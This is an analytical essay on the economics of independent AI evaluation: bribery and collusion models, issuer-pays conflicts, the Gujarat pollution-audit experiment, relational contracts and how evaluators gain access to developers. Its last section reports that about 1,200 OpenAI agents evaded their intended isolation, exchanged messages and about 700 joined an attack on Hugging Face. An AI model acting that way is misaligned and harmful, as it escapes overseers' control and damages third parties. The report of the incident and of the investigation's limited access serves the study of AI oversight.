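In an evaluation, the owner is in the worker's position, the evaluator in the engineer's and the audience in the boss's. Take again the evaluation firm that gains, in reputation, only 3 of the 10 that publishing a flaw is worth. A false clean report is worth 8 to the owner of a flawed system, because it gains 2 instead of losing 6. Any secret payment between 3 and 8 therefore leaves both of them better off. There are three ways to make such a payment unprofitable:

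- Reward discovery. If a funder pays a bonus of just over 5 for each flaw, an honest report is worth more to the evaluator than the owner would pay for a false one. With one flawed system in five, the bonuses cost about 1 per evaluation.
- Raise the chance of exposure. Suppose a second evaluator repeats the test with probability *r*, and an evaluator caught lying loses a license worth 12. The owner will then pay at most 8(1 − *r*), and the evaluator will want at least 3 + 12*r*. They cannot agree if *r* is above 1/4. If a repeat costs 1, like the original test, this costs about 0.25 per evaluation.
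- Cut the owner's means of paying. If rules against cash and side contracts leave the owner only clumsy favors, and the evaluator values these at less than three eighths of what they cost, the owner would have to spend more than 8 to give the evaluator 3.

Each method has a weakness. Bonuses for finding flaws tempt the evaluator to invent them, second evaluators can also take bribes, and favors are hard to police. Tirole expects that most hidden rewards will not be money.

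A heavier penalty for the owner can also make false reports harder to prevent. If a government adds a fine of 4 for a published flaw, a false report becomes worth 12 to the owner, and the bonus needed to prevent it rises from 5 to 9. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) finds this effect in a model of shareholders, a manager and an auditor. Raising the manager's punishment raises the bribe he may offer, so the shareholders do not want maximum deterrence even if audits are free and punishments have no limit. The model also compares internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external ones, who cost money but never collude. The assumption that external auditors never collude is doubtful when the owner hires them.

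Preventing all collusion may also cost more than it is worth. Suppose one evaluator in ten would take a bribe and nobody can tell which. Bonuses that prevent bribery cost 1 per evaluation, because honest evaluators collect them too. Without the bonuses, two evaluations in a hundred end in a false clean report that costs the public 7, an average of 0.14 per evaluation. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) analyses this trade-off between paying honest and dishonest auditors alike and allowing some corruption, which weakens deterrence.

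An owner can also pay the evaluator to skip the test. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this from paying for a false report. The owner expects 0.4 from an honest test and 2 from a clean report without one, so it would pay up to 1.6 to avoid the test. The bonus of 5 does not prevent such a payment, because an evaluator that runs the test expects only 0.2 × 8 − 1 = 0.6. Rewards alone would prevent it only if finding a flaw were worth at least 13 to the evaluator. Requiring test logs, which show whether the evaluator did the work, is usually cheaper.

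### When the owner's business is the reward

An owner that chooses and pays its evaluator can influence it without a bribe, through the prospect of another contract. Economists call this the *issuer-pays* conflict, because companies that issue bonds pay to have them rated. In 2012 Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro modeled rating agencies that weigh the fee for a generous rating against the expected damage to their reputation. In their model, generous ratings are most profitable when investors are trusting and defaults are rare, because few people then discover that the ratings were too high.

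Evidence from credit ratings fits this explanation. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison within a single agency, where the team that monitored existing ratings of collateralized debt obligations judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. In another comparison, of companies rated by both an issuer-paid and an investor-paid agency, the two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

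#### Access as payment

Many AI evaluators avoid this conflict by refusing fees, but they still need access that only the model's owner can provide. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that METR told its readers it has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, because it works with unreleased models and uses AI products without paying the full computing cost. METR says it otherwise takes no payment from AI companies or their employees.

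Suppose an evaluator values next year's access at 20. Publishing a harsh report would bring it a reputational gain worth 3, but would reduce its chance of getting that access from 90% to 70%, an expected loss of 4. The evaluator therefore has a reason to soften the report even if the owner threatens and promises nothing, so a ban on payments does not help. It may soften its wording without noticing why.

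Owners also control how much access they give. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, but SecureBio reported that it received four. The AEF-1 standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. NPR quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who says that evaluators are rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power". Nothing suggests that OpenAI shortened the test to punish SecureBio, and a hurried launch would explain it equally well. But an evaluator that depends on a company for access has reason to avoid annoying it.

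Other business between an evaluator and the company it evaluates creates a more familiar conflict of interest. Anthropic chose Accenture for embedded evaluation, and the two firms also work together to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. NPR found that neither firm mentioned the possible conflict in its press release. For much the same reason, American laws restrict the other services that financial auditors and rating agencies can sell to the companies they examine.

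### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the state pollution board could strike off auditors that filed false reports. Despite these rules, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The average plant that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000.

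Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system over two years, 2009 and 2010. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half of them for the new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised money for, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
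- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the probability but not the dates.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, so average pay stayed the same.

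Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the other plants, whose auditors did not expect it. The table compares the two systems at that point. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings of airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |
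| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit for airborne particles, while repeat readings showed that 59% were. The new system made false reports of compliance about 80% less likely but did not end them. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

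Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average reduction. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they believed those readings were genuine.

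#### Which part did the work

The experiment cannot show how much each part of the new system contributed, because every plant in that system got all the parts at once. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and the researchers expected some of them to fail alone. If a central pool paid the fee but the plant chose the auditor, the plant could still shop for a lenient one. A randomly assigned auditor might still skip the measurements if the fee did not cover their cost. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe.

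Accuracy pay began only in the second year, so the timing gives some evidence about its effect. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. The jump suggests that the incentive mattered, but something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that repeat checks helped, since auditors at plants under the old system reported more accurately if they had recently had a reading repeated.

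The results may not carry over to other industries. A college can measure the same chimney ten days later, while a second AI evaluator would need its own access to the same version of the model. Plants in Gujarat also had good reason to fear honest audits, because about one in ten of those that submitted audits had lost water or electricity at least once in the year before the experiment. The experiment also did not test who would fund the pool in the long run.

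### Paying later or checking now

Paying an evaluator for accuracy requires something to compare its report with. In Gujarat, the report was compared with a second reading. For many systems, it becomes clear whether the report was accurate only after years of use, and the evaluator cannot wait that long to be paid.

Xia (2025), in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, studies a firm that hires a consultant to predict whether a new product will be profitable over the long run. The firm has to pay before it knows whether the prediction was right, so it ties the pay to early signs such as first sales. In the paper's simple case, the cheapest contract pays the consultant only if the report and the early sign agree. Even very noisy signs can give the consultant a reason to do the work, provided they carry some information about every possible outcome. The noisier the signs,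 the more the firm has to pay.

In the worked example, suppose the test costs 1 and the funder cannot see whether the evaluator ran it. The pay then has to make testing at least as attractive to the evaluator as always guessing "sound" or always guessing "flawed". The early sign could be the number of complaints in the first three months.

| How often the early sign is right | Pay for a matching "sound" report | Pay for a matching "flawed" report | Average cost to the funder |
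|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1.25 | 5 | 2 |
| 70% of the time | 5.94 | 9.69 | 4.68 |
| 60% of the time | 13.75 | 17.50 | 8.70 |

An evaluator has to earn more for a matching "flawed" report than for a matching "sound" one, because flaws are rare and an evaluator that always reports "sound" is usually right. At 70%, the funder would save money by paying up to 2.68 for a second check that settles the question immediately.

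Repairs can distort later evidence. If the owner repairs a flaw after an honest report, no accidents follow, and the evaluator looks wrong. Ye (2026), in *Washed Out by the Crowd?*, examines a similar problem, in which later reviewers correct an analyst's first report. Let *S* be the probability that a correct first report leads to a correct final one, *R* the probability that reviewers correct a mistaken one, and Δ the amount by which careful work raises the chance that the first report is right. There are two ways to pay the analyst:

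- If the final report is correct, the bonus becomes Δ(*S* − *R*) more likely when the analyst works carefully.
- If the first and final reports agree, it becomes Δ(*S* + *R* − 1) more likely.

Paying the analyst for agreement works better than paying for a correct final report when reviewers correct more than half of all mistakes. If Δ is 0.3, *S* is 0.95, *R* is 0.8 and careful work costs the analyst 1, the analyst needs a bonus of about 22 for a correct final report but only 4.4 for agreement. If reviewers correct only a fifth of mistakes, the two figures are reversed. When the truth becomes known and the first report is still on record, it is better still to pay the analyst if that report was correct, and a bonus of 3.3 is enough.

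Ye assumes that reviewers want to be right. A system's owner usually wants a favorable report, so paying the evaluator when its draft survives the owner's review would reward flattery. Basing pay on agreement with a second reviewer makes sense only if the owner did not choose that reviewer. The parties also have to keep the evaluator's original report, or nobody can tell later what the evaluator got right.

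#### The cost of a second opinion

A second opinion can also be too expensive. *Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues) gives an example in which good work costs the agent 1 and is worth 2 to the buyer, but only an inspection that costs 1 can reveal whether the agent did it. The buyer pays 1 for the work and 1 for the inspection and gains nothing, although honest cooperation without an inspection would have produced a gain of 1.

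Random inspections reduce the cost. The buyer can inspect one job in ten and pay 10 when the work proves good, which leaves it 0.9 on average. Inspecting one in a hundred and paying 100 leaves it more, and no plan is best because a rarer check with a larger payment always saves more. In practice, an agent would doubt that the payment would come, or would dislike the gamble. Garbuz and colleagues show that a best plan exists if the buyer may never pay more after an inspection than it would have paid without one. Gujarat's more modest scheme checked one reading in five, and its top rate was only 17% above the average.

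A direct check is therefore better when someone can repeat the test soon, on the same version, at reasonable cost. Waiting is useful mainly for faults that appear only in widespread use. It works badly if the owner keeps the records of those faults, because the evaluator's pay then depends on what the owner writes down.

### How current rules treat choice and pay

Most current rules on AI evaluation deal more with whether an evaluation takes place than with who arranges it. Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits, but the issuer-pays conflict would remain if each developer hired its own auditor, since a developer that must buy an audit every year is a valuable client. NPR reported that Kokotajlo thinks the law should require outside evaluations and set how extensive they are, since a short audit with little access could otherwise satisfy the requirement.

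California's licenses can keep out incompetent evaluators, and the threat of losing a license gives evaluators a reason to refuse bribes. But the plants in Gujarat also had to choose among certified auditors, who falsely reported nearly a third of readings as compliant. Certification probably needs repeat checks to work, because a regulator can't revoke an evaluator's license for a false report that nobody detects.

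Under the White House Accord, six companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The promise is voluntary, so it can start quickly and adapt as testing methods improve. It also leaves the companies free to choose the evaluator and settle the terms, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

#### Who else could pay

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may approve whatever those companies do. They list several other sources of funding but recommend none yet because, with a few exceptions, there is little evidence about them. The table lists the main options with arguments for and against each.

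| Who pays | Why it might help | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | The owner pays no fee | The evaluator still depends on the owner for access, and donors can lose interest |
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They care only about losses they cover, and some want to exclude AI risks |
| Large customers | They want to know whether the product is safe for them | Each would rather let another customer pay, and none pays for harm to strangers |
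| A levy on the industry | A small charge could pay for many more evaluators | Owners may influence the body that spends the money |
| A pool run by a regulator | The owner cannot withhold payment | Officials may lack expertise or come under political pressure |

Changing who pays does not remove the conflict of interest if the owner still chooses the evaluator. An owner could reject strict evaluators and let a common pool pay for a lenient one. A third body that assigns evaluators would prevent this, but the price would also have to be fixed, because an evaluator that the owner cannot dismiss could otherwise demand a large payment to suppress a bad report.

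#### Too few evaluators to choose from

Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because more auditors wanted the work than the researchers needed, and any certified firm could measure the same pollutants. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluations of the most advanced AI, including 21 to 50 at METR and about 15 to 20 at Apollo. These organizations also specialize, so a lottery could send Apollo, which studies deception, to assess biological risks that SecureBio understands much better.

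The shortage of experts also makes independence harder. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. METR shares a research center with some AI company staff, and some METR staff have close personal relationships with people at the companies. A strict ban on such ties would exclude many people with the expertise to evaluate the companies, but disclosure alone leaves readers to guess how much the ties matter.

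The shortage also weakens legal duties. According to Brundage and colleagues, the European code of practice requires signatories to have outside evaluations at least to the extent that they can find qualified evaluators. A company can have a legitimate excuse for not having them while qualified evaluators are scarce, and low pay contributes to the shortage.

For now, a third body could choose from a short list of evaluators qualified for the particular question, and the owner could have a limited right to object to a conflict of interest. The third body could also set a fee high enough to attract new evaluators and pay a second team to repeat part of the work. Brundage and colleagues propose a related safeguard, an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. They model it on the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies. That body decides who can audit, investigates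 auditors and sets fines, but public companies still choose and pay their own auditors. When Congress created it in 2002, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favor of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left that requirement out.

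## What changes when the parties expect to deal again

An owner that wants to work with the same evaluator next year has a reason to keep its promises this year, including promises that no court would enforce. An agreement that depends on this incentive is a *relational contract*. Halac (2012) calls such a contract self-enforcing if both parties would rather honor it and continue than break it and part. Neither side can therefore credibly promise to give up more than the relationship is worth to it. But the evaluator also wants to come back next year, which gives it a reason to write a report that the owner finds acceptable.

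### What the owner would lose by breaking its word

Suppose a party gains *g* by breaking a promise today and then loses *v* in every later period, because the other side stops dealing with it. The discount factor δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the party puts on the next period's payoff relative to this one's. Its later losses are worth *v*δ + *v*δ² + *v*δ³ and so on, which adds up to *v*δ/(1 − δ). It keeps its word only if

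*g* ≤ *v*δ/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ *g*/(*g* + *v*)

In the worked example, an owner that has promised to publish everything expects 0.4 a period, and hiding a flaw saves it 6. If the evaluator would then never work with it again, the owner will keep its promise only if δ is at least 6/6.4 = 0.9375. With one evaluation a year, this means discounting next year's income by no more than 6.25%. A 10% chance each year that the relationship ends for some unrelated reason is enough to make the owner break its promise, because it lowers δ to 0.9 even if the owner is perfectly patient.

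The promise is much easier to keep if the audience notices when the evaluator leaves. If the owner then loses 2 a period (the 0.4 plus another 1.6 in lost trust), a δ of 6/8 = 0.75 is enough. The silent exit in METR's spring pilot removed most of this pressure.

An owner that can easily find another evaluator has little to lose by breaking a promise, and nothing to lose if the replacement starts immediately and doesn't know about the broken promise. Even with δ close to 1, the owner would have to go without an evaluator for 15 periods before the lost payoffs of 0.4 per period added up to 6. Evaluators can therefore protect themselves by telling one another which owners broke promises, but this is hard when contracts require their terms to be kept secret.

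The owner usually knows better than the evaluator how easily it could find a replacement. Halac's *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) studies an employer in this position. If the employer sets the terms, she wants to understate her alternatives so that the worker believes her promises, and then break those promises. If the worker sets the terms, she wants to exaggerate her alternatives to get a better deal. An evaluator should therefore give little weight to an owner's assurance that it could not manage without the evaluator.

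#### Moving the gains or the control

A fixed payment can make the owner's promise more credible. Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, shows that the best self-enforcing contract often offers the same terms in every period. In the worked example, the evaluator could pay the owner a flat 1 before each test. The owner would then have 1.4 a period to lose, and the necessary δ would fall from 0.9375 to 6/7.4 = 0.81. The payment would take the evaluator's entire gain, but it would give the owner no reason to plant a flaw because it doesn't depend on the result.

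The parties could instead change who controls the report. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy argued in 2002 that ownership affects which promises people can keep, because the owner of an asset faces different temptations from someone who only uses it. Suppose the earlier arrangement had no judge to remove trade secrets from the report, so the parties had to trust each other to make the same cuts. Each side still expects 0.8 per period.

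| Who controls the report | What that side promises | Gain from breaking the promise | Necessary δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | To publish flaws | 4 | 0.83 |
| Evaluator | To leave out trade secrets | 1 | 0.56 |

The evaluator gains only 1 by publishing the secrets, because readers care mainly about the flaw. It can therefore keep its promise at a δ where the owner would break its own. This favors giving the evaluator the right to publish, provided that it couldn't profit more from the secrets in another way. If a rival would pay 10 for them, the δ needed for the evaluator to keep its promise rises to 0.93. In October 2026, developers feared that evaluators' staff would give in to this larger temptation and take secrets to rivals.

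Relational promises also work only if the parties don't know when the relationship will end. If both sides know which evaluation will be the last, the owner has no future dealings to protect and hides any flaw it finds. The evaluator expects this, so good conduct in the evaluation before the last also goes unrewarded, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. OpenAI's November pilots have fixed end dates, so they have to rely more on contract terms than a relationship with no planned end would.

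### What the evaluator would lose by being honest

In 1981 Linda DeAngelo explained why auditors often charge new clients less than the first audit costs them. The first audit costs more than later ones because the auditor has to learn how the client's business works. If the first audit costs 10 and each later one costs 6, clients can switch for free, and auditors use a discount factor δ of 0.9, competition brings the fee down to 6.4 every year. The auditor loses 3.6 in the first year and earns 0.4 in each later year, with a present value of 0.4 × 9 = 3.6. A rival cannot profitably charge less because it would have to pay the same learning cost.

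The auditor depends on the client because it could lose the later profit of 0.4 a year, not because its first fee was low. The money it gave up on the first audit is gone whatever it does next, and the later profit would exist even if a law banned low-priced first audits. An AI evaluator that has spent months building tests for one developer's systems is in a similar position, although its return may come as access instead of fees.

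An auditor with more clients has a stronger financial reason to be honest. Suppose an auditor always loses the client it offends with an honest report, and loses every client if a lenient report is exposed. With *n* equally valuable clients, an honest report leaves *n* − 1, and a lenient one leaves (1 − *d*)*n* on average, where *d* is the chance of exposure. Honesty is therefore the better financial choice only when *d* is greater than 1/*n*. An auditor with 20 clients has a financial reason to be honest if the chance of exposure is above 5%. With four clients, the chance must be above 25%, and an auditor with a single client has no financial reason to be honest.

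METR's spring assessment covered four companies. In the October talks, the parties considered a ban on working at two laboratories at once, which would leave each embedded evaluator with a single client. A company that insists on the ban could reduce the harm of relying on one client by guaranteeing access for several years, whatever the evaluator publishes.

*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) tests the rating agencies' claim that they would never inflate ratings because their reputations are at stake. In the paper's model, this is true only if a large enough share of an agency's income comes from something other than rating complex products. When rating complex products becomes a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough, because it can profit by using that reputation up.

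Mathis and colleagues also found that over eight years, other things being equal, the three main agencies gave their top rating to a growing proportion of securities backed by subprime mortgages. This fits the model, but agencies that honestly misjudged the housing market could have produced the same trend.

The few studies of auditors do not all show that they favor important clients. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) looked at how client size affected individual audit offices. Among companies in possible distress, larger clients were more likely to receive a warning that they might not survive. Larger clients in general also had smaller accounting accruals, the adjustments that give managers most room to improve reported earnings. One explanation is that an auditor risks more lawsuits and damage to its reputation when a large client fails. The result does not rule out favoritism in individual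 cases, and it comes from financial audit, where courts and regulators have long punished auditors.

#### Two reputations at once

An evaluator can also have a different reputation with each side. Frenkel (2015), in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, models a rating agency that wants investors to think it credible and the companies it rates to think it lenient. In a market with few issuers, such as the one for complex mortgage securities, the agency may inflate a rating to show the other issuers that it is lenient. Each issuer comes back often enough to make this private reputation for leniency worthwhile.

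AI evaluators also serve a handful of large developers, who are likely to hear how an evaluator treated their competitors. The rating agency in Frenkel's model inflates ratings deliberately, and there is no evidence that any AI evaluator does so. But if developers prefer evaluators who have caused other developers little trouble, the more lenient evaluators will get the work even if none of them changes its behavior.

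### Replacing the auditor regularly

Limiting how long an auditor can serve a client reduces the future profit the auditor would lose by offending that client. Under a ten-year limit, an auditor in its ninth year has one more year of profit to protect, and in its tenth year it has none. Aier, Jones and Schroeder (2013) argue that mandatory rotation shifts bargaining power from the client to the auditor, which can then issue a warning about the client's survival without worrying about being replaced. They also expect fees to rise, because auditors would no longer offer a first-year discount.

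European Union law requires companies to change auditors after ten years but allows 20 if the company puts the audit out to tender halfway. The US Congress left mandatory rotation out of the 2002 law but asked its audit office to study it. The office estimated in 2003 that the first year after a forced change could cost 43% to 128% more than keeping the old auditor. The costs of 10 and 6 assumed in the example above give an increase of 67%, which is within that range. At those costs, changing auditors every ten years adds about 7% to the average cost of an audit, and changing every three years adds about 22%.

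New auditors also miss things. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy reported in 2004 that fraudulent financial reporting was more likely in an auditor's first three years with a client. They found no evidence that it was more likely after a long relationship. Companies already in trouble may change auditors more often, which could explain part of the pattern, but the result does not support the idea that long tenure is the main problem.

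A client that changes audit firms may still work with the same auditors. Arthur Andersen, which had audited the energy company Enron, collapsed in 2002, and many of its staff joined other audit firms. Among 407 former Andersen clients, those for which switching auditors would have been more costly were more likely to follow their old audit team to its new employer.

In Gujarat, a three-year limit on auditing the same plant did not stop auditors from falsely reporting nearly a third of readings as compliant. Rotation limits what an auditor earns from one plant, but a reputation for leniency, Frenkel's second reputation, can still attract other plants. Rotation probably works better if someone other than the plant's owner chooses the replacement.

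For AI developers, rotating whole evaluation organizations would be expensive because few people can do the work and each needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Rotating the staff within an evaluator, or having a second evaluator repeat part of the work, would keep more of that knowledge. But with staff rotation, the old and new staff would still work for the same evaluator, which wants continued access.

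### When more agencies compete

For a long time Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated credit rating, until a third agency, Fitch, gained a substantial share. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied how the two older agencies responded. Three things happened as Fitch grew:

- The older agencies' ratings rose.
- Their ratings agreed less closely with the interest rates that investors demanded, so they contained less of what the market thought about risk.
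- Their ratings became worse at predicting which borrowers would default.

The last two findings matter most. If ratings had risen only because companies became safer, they should have predicted defaults as well as before.

Fitch did not gain customers at random. It might, for instance, have grown most in industries that already had higher ratings for other reasons. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) reexamined the question for corporate bonds in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they allowed for hidden differences between industries.

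Evidence on government credit ratings is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings from 2000 to 2016. Standard & Poor's and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. DBRS seems to have used fairly lenient ratings to win business. Stronger regulation weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to gain market share.

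Lo (2012), in *Reputation and Competition among Information Intermediaries*, suggests that competition might do harm because it lowers the value of a good reputation without reducing what an agency gains immediately by lying. Suppose a false rating earns an agency 1 today and has a one in ten chance of exposure, which would end all future profits. With a discount factor of 0.9 and profits of 2 a year, the agency's expected loss from lying is 0.1 × 18 = 1.8, so it tells the truth. If competitors reduce its profits to 1 a year, the expected loss falls to 0.9, which is less than the gain of 1, so it lies.

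The value of a reputation also changes with the state of the market. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro find in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* that ratings are likely to be less accurate in a boom, when fees are high and few borrowers default. Good analysts are also harder to keep then, because other employers want them. AI evaluators now work in a boom with many of these features, and the best can earn far more at the companies they evaluate.

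Reputation protects readers even less when the product is new, because an evaluator with no record in a field has no reputation there to lose. These findings are a reason to be cautious about expecting more AI evaluators to make evaluations more reliable. Having more evaluators would make random assignment easier, but if developers keep choosing their own evaluators, it would also give them a larger number of lenient ones to choose from.

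### When candor brings harder terms

In a lasting relationship, an owner can also be worse off for being open. Soviet planners based a factory's target for each year on its output the year before, so managers held output down. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Similarly, an owner that hands over its incident logs within a day can expect every later evaluator to want them as quickly, and one that volunteers a problem the tests missed can expect more tests.

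Suppose the owner gains 1 from telling the evaluator about such a problem, because the evaluator helps to fix it. The evaluator then adds checks that cost the owner 0.3 in each later period. The owner reports the problem only if 0.3δ/(1 − δ) is at most 1, which means δ is at most about 0.77.

A patient owner therefore keeps quiet. In the worked example, an owner needs a δ of at least 0.9375 to keep its promise to publish. At that δ, speaking up would gain the owner 1 now and lose it 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 later. The patience that makes an owner keep its promises about the test results also makes it hide what the tests do not reveal. Even with a watchful audience, when a δ of 0.75 is enough to keep the promise, only owners with a δ between 0.75 and 0.77 would both keep it and speak up.

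An evaluator could promise not to add checks in response to voluntary disclosures, but it may find that promise hard to keep when an owner discloses something alarming. Treating hidden problems more harshly than disclosed ones is probably more realistic. If half of all hidden problems come out anyway, and each then leads to checks that reduce the owner's payoff by 0.7 a period, hiding a problem reduces that payoff by 0.35 a period on average. Disclosing it reduces the payoff by only 0.3, so the owner does better to disclose at any δ.

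### Starting small

Two parties who have never worked together do not know how far they can trust each other. Joel Watson showed in 1999 how such partners can build cooperation by keeping the stakes low at first and raising them over time. An untrustworthy partner may then reveal itself before it can do much damage.

Suppose an owner thinks there is a 20% chance that a new evaluator leaks secrets. Full access is worth 1 per period to the owner if the evaluator is careful, but a leak costs the owner 9 and ends the relationship. The owner's discount factor δ is 0.5, so an endless run of good periods starting next period is worth 1 today.

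- Full access immediately: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 in the first period, and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from later ones, for a total of **−0.2**
- A tenth of the access at first, then all of it: −0.1 in the first period, and 0.8 from later ones, for a total of **0.7**

The owner refuses to grant full access immediately but accepts a gradual start. This result assumes that a leaky evaluator leaks at the first opportunity, which is likely if it is careless. A dishonest evaluator could behave well until it has access to something worth stealing. If access rises from a tenth to full after one period, such an evaluator will wait unless its discount factor δ is below 0.1.

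To make a dishonest evaluator reveal itself early, the owner must increase access slowly enough that the evaluator gains nothing by waiting to cheat. This means multiplying access by less than 1/δ each period, where δ is the evaluator's discount factor. If δ is 0.5, access can nearly double each period and go from a tenth to full in four steps. If δ is 0.9, this takes 22 steps, or five and a half years with quarterly evaluations. Starting small is therefore a very slow way to expose patient cheats, though it exposes careless partners quickly.

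A similar rule covers the timing of rewards. In *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Ray studies a relationship in which one party can commit to the current agreement and the other can break it. Every efficient sequence of agreements eventually reaches the terms the second party likes best, because the prospect of better terms keeps that party from breaking the earlier agreements. By this logic, an evaluator that could leak secrets should get its deepest access last.

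#### What the tiers and pilots test

METR's record with developers looks much like a gradual start. In 2023 it ran tests under non-disclosure agreements. In 2025 it reviewed a single Anthropic report, which argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts and answered requests for more evidence. METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought some of Anthropic's reasoning overconfident and disputed one of its main arguments. It also judged the redactions justified on balance. In 2026 METR moved on to the four-company pilot and then to its employee-like access at Anthropic.

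METR's access grew even though it had published disagreements, which is mildly encouraging. But one evaluator keeping its access doesn't show whether others lost theirs, and METR's disagreements in 2025 did not change its overall conclusion. Demand for outside scrutiny also rose quickly over the same period, so Anthropic might have widened METR's access anyway.

Starting small works as Watson's theory suggests if access widens because an evaluator kept secrets and got its facts right. But if access widens because the findings were convenient, starting small selects for lenient evaluators, and outsiders can't easily tell which is happening. An agreement could set the conditions for wider access in advance, such as no leaks and no uncorrected factual errors, so that refusing an evaluator that met them would be a visible decision.

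Anthropic's first tier gives new evaluators narrow access and requires them to get approval before publishing. The theory supports narrow access. The case for requiring approval is weaker, because an evaluator with narrow access has little to reveal. Anthropic explains that newcomers need time to learn how its models work, but this supports a right to correct errors before publication more than a right to approve the text.

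OpenAI's short pilots can show whether an evaluator is competent and works well with the company's staff, but not much about whether it would misuse secrets, because a dishonest evaluator could easily behave for six weeks.

Evaluators also need to be wary of owners that start generously. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) models a worker who chooses among actions according to how well each has paid on average. In the paper's example, the worker can do nothing, make a moderate effort that costs 1/6 and succeeds half the time, or make a full effort that costs 1/2 and always succeeds. Success is worth 1 to the employer.

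If the employer pays a constant rate for success, she earns at most 1/3 per period. She does better by paying a rate slightly above 2/3 for the first half of the relationship and nothing for the second. The worker remembers the earlier pay and keeps making a moderate effort after it stops. The employer then averages 5/12 per period, a quarter more than the most she can earn with a constant rate, and the worker ends up with about zero.

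An evaluator that judges an owner by its average record over several years could similarly keep vouching for it long after the owner has stopped providing access. It should give recent conduct more weight. Guruganesh and colleagues also find that the employer's advantage shrinks sharply when she is unsure how long the relationship will last, because she can't time the change. A pilot with a fixed end date removes that uncertainty.

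### How access grew during the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages during a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on an outside inquiry by two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They worked from transcripts of what individual agents had done and thought.

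| Visit | Transcripts | What the evaluators knew about coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Too little to draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The set held only a minority of the agents' activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The set held a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board |

After the first visit, the evaluators proposed a broader set of data that would show whether they had seen everything relevant. They offered to go ahead without it if they could describe in their report what was missing. OpenAI chose that option, saying reconstructing the full data would take too long. On the second visit, the evaluators picked messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. Their next draft warned that they might be missing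 important events. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the evaluators had about 30% of the activity, and invited them back to see a more complete set.

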